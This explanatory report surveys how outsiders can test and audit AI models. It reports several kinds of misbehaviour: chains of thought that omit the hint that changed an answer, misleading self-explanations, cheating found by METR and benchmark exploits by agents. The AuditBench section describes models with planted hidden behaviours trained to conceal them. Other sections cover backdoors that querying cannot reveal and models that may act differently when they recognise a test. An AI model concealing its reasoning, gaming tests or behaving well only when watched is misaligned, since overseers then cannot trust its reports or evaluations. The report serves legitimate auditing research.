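A stroke model and a chatbot also differ in their outputs. The stroke model returns the same exact number each time, so two queries can reveal a shift of 1 in log-odds. With a chatbot, a researcher has to estimate a rate from many graded answers. If the chatbot refuses 10% of one kind of question, a shift of 1 in log-odds would raise that to about 23%. The researcher would need about 120 answers to each kind of question to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

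She can still use the method on a language model by fitting a surrogate to features she has chosen, as in the refusal example. The surrogate's R² then measures its fit only on the questions she wrote. Liu and Yang suggest that Astra's task may have been easier because their networks had few inputs and were smooth.

### When stated reasons omit the cause

Many language models also write out a chain of thought before they answer, and any chatbot will produce an explanation afterwards if asked. An outsider can test these explanations by changing a detail in the question that should not affect the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

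Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to questions, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the added features. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied a similar test to newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

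Young extended Anthropic's test to 12 models with published weights. The test works as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. For example, the hint may claim that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint as a reason for the answer.

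The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young asked each plain question only once, so a few of the changed answers may be due to chance. Asking the plain question several times would measure this.

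DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. The gap could arise because Young's hints were more explicit, the graders applied different standards, or the model had changed. Grading standards alone can change the rate considerably. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three graders judged the same 10,276 cases and gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one grader and seventh under another. For hints about the professor, one grader accepted almost any mention of him and gave a rate of 97.3%, while another asked whether the answer depended on him and gave 53.9%. Readers therefore need the grader's instructions to interpret an acknowledgement rate.

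The test also cannot prove that an account is accurate, because an account that mentions the hint may still be wrong about the rest. It can only prove, when the hint is missing, that the account left out something that changed the answer.

Many interfaces to closed models show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. If a summary omits the hint, an outsider can't tell whether the reasoning omitted it too. The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Even people who can read the full reasoning may learn less from it in future, because OpenAI said in 2026 that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning.

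### Whether self-explanations help people predict

A model's explanation of its answer may be useful even if it is incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer to a similar question. The researchers turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. For most of the datasets, they paired each question with one about another real record that differed in at most two features. Five other AI models then predicted the model's answer to the second question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer.

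The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts the model's behaviour correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. By the same formula, the researcher's account of refusals gained 15 of a possible 24 points, or 62.5%, over always predicting that the model won't refuse, though she wrote the questions to suit her account.

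All 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave explanations that helped readers predict their answers. The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models, and from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes across subjects. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied randomly. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

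Most of the benefit did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the GPT-5 family's explanations with ones written by other companies' models that had given the same answers, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. They read the difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders cannot see. The difference appeared in all five families but never exceeded 4.3 points. An outsider can therefore get most of the benefit from any capable model's guess about why the original model gave its answer.

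Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. The researchers could tell that it did not follow this principle only because they also swapped the men and women, and it then chose to swerve.

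Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations from older models such as GPT-4 helped both people and AI judges predict the models' behaviour. A weaker AI judge gained about 30 percentage points in accuracy and a stronger one about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted better without help. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Part of it may have come from judges being more willing to guess when they had explanations. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the judge often declined to predict.

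The results of the hint tests and the prediction tests are compatible, because an explanation can omit a planted hint and still describe how the model usually treats heart patients. Mayne and colleagues point out that their result is an average and comes from settings where the model had no clear reason to mislead. It therefore gives little assurance about a model that might have such a reason.

The medicine researcher can test the model's own explanation like any other. Suppose she asks why it refused to say how much of an opioid to take, and it replies that an overdose could be fatal. That reason applies equally to paracetamol, which is not addictive but can kill in overdose. If 20 of her 50 questions about how much to take of other drugs concerned paracetamol, and the model answered 19 of those 20, then its stated reason wrongly predicts that it would refuse them, while her explanation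 fits the results. She could ask the model for a more exact reason, but she would have to test that on new questions too.

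## Explain results across many benchmarks by a few abilities

The account of refusals explains one behaviour of one model. Benchmark scores are public for hundreds of models, including closed ones, and researchers can use them to explain results on dozens of tests by a few abilities.

### Why a few numbers can replace many scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ranked open models on each of 19 groups of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The correlations between pairs of rankings averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

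Invented scores for four models show how a few numbers can stand in for many results:

| | School maths | Coding | Science | Research maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 50% | 27% | 12% | Not tested |
| **Model B** | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| **Model C** | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| **Model D** | Not tested | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Each model beats the ones above it on every test they share. Suppose the models have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from top to bottom, and the tests have difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, turns these numbers into a chance of success:

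chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit above difficulty and the slope is 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, which is Model B's score on school maths. A slope of 2 would raise that to 88%, because a steeper slope separates models of similar ability more sharply.

With every slope set to 1, these eight numbers reproduce all 14 scores and predict the two missing ones: 5% for Model A on research maths and 95% for Model D on school maths. If Model D then scored 60% on school maths, a single ability could not describe its scores.

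According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, GPT-6 Astra beats Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 65.5% to 61.2% on a coding benchmark but loses 41.4% to 53.9% on a benchmark of business workflows. A single ability can't explain both gaps unless one of them is due to chance.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to whole benchmarks. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusted each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that share no benchmark can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took. Google DeepMind, whose models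 are on the scale, funded the work and supplied two of its authors.

Epoch AI publishes the results of this method as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rates only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The table shows Epoch AI's values for the four highest-rated models released by the end of July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, with Kimi K3 for comparison:

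| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of each other and each interval spans about 6 points, so their order means little. Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 5.2 points, which is about twice the standard error of the difference if the two models' errors are independent. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so earlier scores also change. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier edition and scores 153.1 now.

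Only the differences between ECI values have meaning. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

Ho and colleagues used time horizons to test whether their ability estimates predict anything beyond the benchmarks. They fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used individual benchmarks instead of the ability estimates. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models to compare.

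The index can mislead when a single ability describes a model poorly. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics program, ability estimates should not depend on the test items used, but only if the formula fits exactly. In practice, a model that is unusually good at coding will get too high a value if most of its available scores are for coding. Developers may also publish only their best scores. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

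Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the two developers optimize for different skills. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model that scores 160 overall.

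Outsiders can rerun the index because Epoch AI publishes its code, but not the version Anthropic introduced for its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. That version includes internal benchmarks, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### Predicting new results from public scores

Developers can forecast a model's performance from the computing power they use to train it. Outsiders rarely know that figure for a closed model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use public scores in its place:

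1. They collect the scores of many models on a few standard benchmarks.
2. They find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Statisticians call these sums principal components. Each model's values on the first few serve as its abilities.
3. They take a new task and fit a logistic curve that relates the abilities to the scores of weaker models on it.
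4. They follow the curve upwards to predict how stronger models will do.

Suppose three weak models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 and score 5%, 12% and 27% on a new task. Their log-odds are about −3, −2 and −1, so a model with an ability of 4 should have log-odds of 1, or a score of 73%. The weaker models' scores are enough to predict this jump from 27% to 73%, which might otherwise look like the sudden arrival of a new skill.

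Kearns reports that Ruan and colleagues used 77 models and seven benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained 96.7%. Their method predicted performance on complex new tasks more accurately than formulas based on computing power or model size.

Kearns then compared this method with a new one, which lets a model's size influence its abilities and allows for measurement error in each score. Each method estimated abilities from 18 of the 19 puzzle groups. It learned how those abilities related to the remaining group from the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the top 20%. Kearns repeated this for every group and measured the errors on a log-odds scale:

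| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The difference between the first two methods could easily be chance. Both beat size alone, but their errors are still large. A squared error of 1.47 corresponds to a typical miss of 1.2 in log-odds, so where the method predicts 50%, the true score could well be 23% or 77%. The typical miss also varied greatly between tasks. With Kearns's model, it was 0.3 on the Logical Deduction group and 2.2 on the Web of Lies group. All 19 groups come from the same benchmark, so predicting a different kind of task would probably be harder.

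Kearns's model also requires the number of parameters in each AI model, which developers of closed models seldom publish. An outsider can sometimes reason from scores to size instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that larger open models score higher on its test of factual knowledge. Claude Fable 5 scored high on the test, so Artificial Analysis suggested that it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Better training data could also explain the score.

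### Rating what each task demands

Both approaches learn how hard a task is from models' results on it, so they cannot predict anything about a task that no model has attempted. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) instead rates the tasks themselves. Its 18 rubrics cover what a task may demand, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or an understanding of what other people think. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these rubrics to choose smaller test sets, with GPT-4o rating each task from 0 to 5 on every rubric.

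Researchers can use the ratings to see what a benchmark demands without querying a model. If most tasks in a "reasoning" benchmark rate 4 for knowledge and 1 for logical reasoning, its name is misleading. Researchers can also combine the ratings with a model's results to profile its abilities. For example, they could define a model's spatial ability as the level of spatial demand at which it succeeds half the time.

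Zhou and colleagues report that the ratings predict well whether a model will succeed at a given task, even on new benchmarks. Kearns did not include demand scales in the comparison of prediction errors, so we can't tell from it whether they would do better. The scales also depend on the AI grader that assigns the ratings. If a task is hard for a reason that none of the rubrics covers, such as an awkward answer format, the grader will rate its demands too low and the profile will predict too high a score.

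### Whether a profile explains anything

Low spatial ability doesn't explain a model's failures on spatial tasks if those failures are the only evidence for the low ability. If explanations are judged by whether they predict new results, low spatial ability becomes an explanation when it correctly predicts failures on tasks that weren't used to estimate it.

The researcher can test this with tasks for which a profile of abilities and a single ability score give different predictions. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in spatial reasoning, and its single score is 3. She writes 60 tasks that require level 3 spatial reasoning and little else. With a slope of 1, the single score predicts that the model will solve 50% of them, and the profile predicts 27%. The model solves 18, or 30%. That is about three standard errors below 50%, while its difference from 27% is well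 within chance, so the profile predicted this result better than the single score did.

She still doesn't know why the model is bad at spatial tasks. The developer may have trained it on few diagrams, or the model may lose track of positions over a long answer. Each cause would need a different repair, but the profile would look the same. Biecek and colleagues object that benchmarks in general show whether a model performs but not why it succeeds or fails. A profile partly answers this objection by showing which kinds of task a model will probably fail. That is enough for a customer deciding whether to use the model to read floor plans, but an engineer trying to fix the model also needs to know the cause.

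### The dispute over a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor underlies human intelligence. Researchers now disagree about whether AI models have one. Kearns describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to divide the results of 591 open models among abilities borrowed from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. None of these divisions fit the results acceptably, but they got a good fit with one general factor and one narrower factor. The general factor, which they named "artificial general ability", accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

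Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models tend to do better at everything, which would produce the same pattern without any general ability. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the BIG-Bench Hard scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for well under half of the pattern.

Another of Kearns's results is less convincing. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation in scores, while in Kearns's model, two factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns's model adds size to the standard analysis and also converts scores to log-odds. The conversion, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have removed the dominant factor, because a version that only converted the scores gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%.

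Shared training data could explain some of the remaining correlation. Developers train on much the same internet text, and a model that has learned more from it may improve at law, chemistry and puzzles for separate reasons. Many open models are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, largely to remove redundant ones.

A general factor also depends on the choice of tests, because it can only reflect what those tests have in common. For example, GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by five points on the combined index from Artificial Analysis (2026), but the two tied when the index changed version within a few days. Neither model is likely to have changed much in that time, so the gap probably depended on how the index combined its tests.

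A developer could investigate the cause by training two otherwise identical models, one with extra mathematics in its training data, and checking whether that model also does better in unrelated subjects. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model. The answer matters little for predicting scores as long as developers keep building models the same way.

### Where the predictions fail

In 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Extending the slower trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024, gives about 137 for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out with a score of 150.

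A new training method can also change how abilities relate to each other. In its analysis of the acceleration, Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If so, predicting a new model's essay quality from its mathematics scores, with a formula fitted to older models, could greatly overestimate how well it writes.

Such a prediction was far off for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2 and 27.6% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-arm robot. Astra scored 65.5% and 29.8%. If one ability accounted for scores on both tests, Fable 5.2's coding score of 69.9% would imply about 31% on RoboDojo, but it scored 64.9%. Two earlier models are too few for a careful forecast, but chance is unlikely to explain an error of 34 points. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks it never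 explicitly trained the model to do, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

Saturated tests, on which most models score near 100%, also make it hard to compare models' abilities. With a slope of 1, a model four units above a test's difficulty scores 98.2%, and a model five units above it scores 99.3%. On 500 questions that is a difference of about six answers, which could be luck. The same one-unit gap in ability would raise a score of 50% to 73%. Very hard tests are just as uninformative while almost every model fails them. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

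Some behaviours do not follow ability. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 factual questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and admits it does not know the other 20. Another answers 70 correctly and gets 30 wrong. The second model knows more, but it makes up an answer every time it doesn't know, while the first does so only half the time. An index built from accuracy alone would rank the second model higher.

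A model's score on a test that covers honesty may mostly reflect its knowledge. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge and hallucination by seven points, which Artificial Analysis attributes mainly to higher accuracy. So the lead is little evidence that Fable 5 makes up fewer answers when it does not know. To measure that, a researcher has to count invented answers separately, as a share of the questions the model could not answer correctly.

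Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol is near the top of the ECI with a value of 161, but users could not have used that value to predict the cheating that METR found.

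## Search for unreported behaviour and judge an empty result

A researcher who uses a benchmark, a refusal count or a surrogate starts from a behaviour that somebody has already named. A model may also do things that neither she nor its developer has thought of, such as favouring one country in policy advice. To find these, she has to search without knowing what she is looking for. If she finds nothing, she has to judge how strongly that suggests there is nothing to find.

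### How an open-ended search works

The researcher first has an AI model write a few thousand situations that differ in topic, kind of user, language and length. A second AI model, the investigator, plays the user in each conversation and follows up on anything odd. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in 2025, expands short instructions into conversations of several turns and scores each one for how worrying or bizarre it is. Its 106 default instructions mostly set up opportunities for sabotage, so a search that relies on them could easily miss milder problems.

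An AI grader may not recognise odd behaviour when it sees it. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes an AI judge that dismissed an agent's misbehaviour as "a routine investigation step" until it read a report of the problem. Hodoscope instead looks for distinctive patterns in what agents do, without a predefined list of misbehaviours, and shows them to people. It uncovered a flaw in the coding benchmark Commit0 that let agents recover the correct code from a project's change history. The flaw had inflated five models' scores.

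Odd behaviour in one conversation may be chance, so the last step is to test each candidate on fresh inputs. Suppose the medicine researcher's search produces 40 candidates, one of which is that the model omits warnings about drug interactions when the user claims to be a nurse. She writes 100 new questions that call for such a warning and sends each one twice, with and without the claim. The model omits the warning 31 times with the claim and 9 times without it. It omits the warning only with the claim on 26 questions, and only without it on 4. The 22-point difference has a standard error of 5 points, using the formula for paired questions.

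Even if none of the 40 candidates were real, about two would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. She therefore requires a p-value below 0.05/40, or about 0.1%, which this candidate easily meets. She also tries similar claims, such as being a pharmacist or a patient's daughter, to see how narrow the trigger is.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used this kind of search to check models they had trained themselves. An AI grader scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour the researchers had not intended. It found that some models went on to write the user's next message after finishing an answer. This happened in a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models trained by one method, and the cause was a fault in that method's training data. The researchers could not reliably reproduce the grader's other findings, even with about 17,000 new answers. An outsider could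 have found the extra messages this way, but could not have found the faulty data that caused them.

### How often a search succeeds

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure how often investigators find a hidden behaviour. This requires models whose hidden behaviour is already known, so they planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers, while others need a trigger. For instance, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

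Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. According to their summary of the work, the models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time when asked, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. A second round of training taught the models to conceal the behaviour. The milder version gave them evasive answers to imitate. The stricter version also penalized confessions, which cut the confession rate to 1–2%. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 models.

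The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After generating 25,000 tokens, it listed up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if an AI grader judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

| Tools | What the investigator can do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Set instructions, send messages and continue conversations | 35.5% |
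| Chat and text completion | Have the model continue raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling | Have the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling | Dictate the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri | Read 50 conversations that Petri selected | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering (white-box) | Alter the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

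The three best tools came with a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. For example, it never used text completion in two thirds of the attempts where that tool was available.

No white-box tool matched these three. On models that were trained on documents and had milder concealment training, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stricter concealment training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Honesty steering did worst because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

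Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behaviour into the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with milder concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stricter concealment training. Text completion has the model continue a document, which fits its success rate of more than 80% on models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies about 31% on models trained on conversations.

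The behaviours the investigator found also depended on the tool it used. With chat alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's conversations, it found the first in 37 attempts and the second in 41. With user sampling, in which the model writes the user's message, it found the favouritism toward Anthropic in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with milder concealment training. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

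An outsider's chances are probably closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%, because most interfaces offer something like ordinary chat. The best tools require control over the raw text the model receives, which a closed interface may not allow. The investigator was also told that the model had a planted behaviour, and was told to keep searching even if it felt certain. An outsider would not know that there was something to find, and might stop sooner.

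### What an empty result is worth

Suppose the researcher believes that one in five models like this one has a serious hidden behaviour. Her search finds such a behaviour 58% of the time when one exists, and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. The one-in-five and 10% figures are invented. AuditBench cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, and even a successful attempt could include nine wrong guesses.

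Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have a hidden behaviour, and the search finds 116 of them and misses 84. Of the 800 sound models, it clears 720. A clean result therefore covers 804 models, of which 84, or about 10%, have a hidden behaviour. The search has halved her suspicion. The remaining probability depends mostly on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Basis | Probability of a hidden behaviour after a clean search |
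|---|---|---|
| 22% | Average over tools on the hardest AuditBench models | 18% |
| 35.5% | Ordinary chat | 15% |
| 58% | Best AuditBench tool | 10% |
| 95% | Illustration | 1% |

Repeating a search with the same tool may not help much, because a tool tends to miss the same behaviours each time. If the best tool always found the same 58% of behaviours and never found the rest, a second clean search would add no information. If the second search instead had an independent 58% chance of success, two clean results would leave about a 5% chance that the model has an unreported behaviour. The researcher will usually learn more by changing her tools than by repeating the search.

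The false-alarm rate matters more when the search finds something. With these numbers, 116 of the 196 models it flags, or 59%, have a hidden behaviour. Testing each candidate on fresh inputs would raise that share.

Nobody knows the detection rate for flaws that arise naturally, because nobody can count the ones that every search has missed. Results on planted behaviours are an uncertain guide to that rate. Planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find, but training the model not to confess may make it harder. The 58.0% also depends on which behaviours were chosen. If every attempt on a given behaviour succeeded or failed together, the figure would rest on just 14 results and have a standard error of 13 points. A rate near 95% is possible on much simpler systems, such as the stroke models that GPT-6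 Astra audited.

Two teams that search separately can roughly estimate how many unreported behaviours they have both missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one team confirms 20 behaviours in a model, another confirms 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or about 67%. If it found the same share of all unreported behaviours, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if some behaviours are hard for both teams to find, which is likely when they use similar tools.

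### What no finite search can rule out

Even the best search leaves some inputs untested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The tester tries 1,000 layouts, all with blue guardrails along the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava. Another does so only where it sees guardrails, and elsewhere takes a risky shortcut. Both behave perfectly in all 1,000 tests, so the tests can't distinguish them, even though half the layouts in real use have no guardrails.

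Santos-Grueiro generalizes this in a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on cues that are more common in tests than elsewhere, or less common.
3. Two possible models behave identically in every tested conversation, whatever the cues there, but differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, no test based on behaviour alone can distinguish the two models. The probability of a test conversation is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and of the model's replies. The tester behaves the same way with both models, and the two models are assumed to behave the same way as each other. Every transcript is therefore equally likely from either model, and so is any score calculated from the transcripts.

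The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption and would be valid without the second. The second matters because it explains why more tests of the same kind may not help. Getting 300 answers without a failure limits the failure rate to about 1% only if the model answers test questions the same way it answers real ones.

The theorem does not show that any existing model behaves this way, or how likely that is. To show that it is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled a test, but not when the signal was only implicit. Testing is still useful, because a clean result rules out every model that would have failed. Santos-Grueiro argues that a tester needs evidence beyond inputs and outputs to learn more than that, but researchers do not yet know which internal features would establish good behaviour. Goldwasser and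 colleagues (2022) proved a related result in cryptography. They showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying would reveal.

A second result limits how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use. A model can respond only to differences it can see, so the gap in how often it does anything is at most

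√(2I)

where I measures how much the cues reveal about whether a conversation is a test. Suppose half of all conversations are tests and the cues let a model guess correctly 80% of the time. I is then 0.19 and the gap is at most 62 percentage points. If the model misbehaved whenever it guessed that a conversation was real, it would do so in 80% of real conversations and 20% of tests. A tester would soon notice. To pass hundreds of tests, the model would have to misbehave only on cues that almost never appear in them.

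### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, the newest from each developer scored highest, and developers have since released stronger models.

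These figures show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly when asked. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more real, so the source of the real conversations could change a model's rank.

Models mention that they may be in a test much less often when they aren't asked. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so unprompted in under 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates, but warns that models may be aware of a test without writing it down.

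Evidence from inside a model supports that warning. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of test conversation turns, the model's activations suggested awareness of being evaluated but its text did not. The text showed awareness in only 1.1% of turns, so someone reading transcripts would have missed most cases.

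GPT-6 Astra shows how this affects an empty result. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, discusses what appears to be the test behind OpenAI's claim that Astra never went beyond its authorized target. The test included a tempting shortcut in the software around some hard hacking problems. The post argues that Astra probably recognised the test, because it reasoned about how it would be graded in half the cases. Astra left the shortcut alone in all of them, including the half without such reasoning. In that half, it either behaved well for other reasons or recognised the test without writing so.

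Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, ran its own tests and also saw little misbehaviour. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, given how often Astra recognised tests, the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model because that model appeared to recognise the tests.

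Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does, and the evidence reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is mixed. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

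An outsider who can't suppress a model's activations can still adapt Li and colleagues' method, which needs only ordinary queries. She has the model rate how test-like each conversation looks, then checks whether misbehaviour is more common in those it rates as more realistic. Suppose she finds 9 failures in the 200 most realistic conversations and none in the 200 most test-like. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. But the difference may arise because the realistic conversations are longer or harder, so she should next compare test-like and realistic versions of the same request. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one, since the model might treat both versions as tests.

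### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, disputes all five of Casper and colleagues' main objections to black-box audits. She replied on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

| Casper and colleagues' objection to black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so auditors must guess which ones matter | Auditors can use records of how the system treated real people |
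| Auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately | An audit should establish whether something is wrong, not where |
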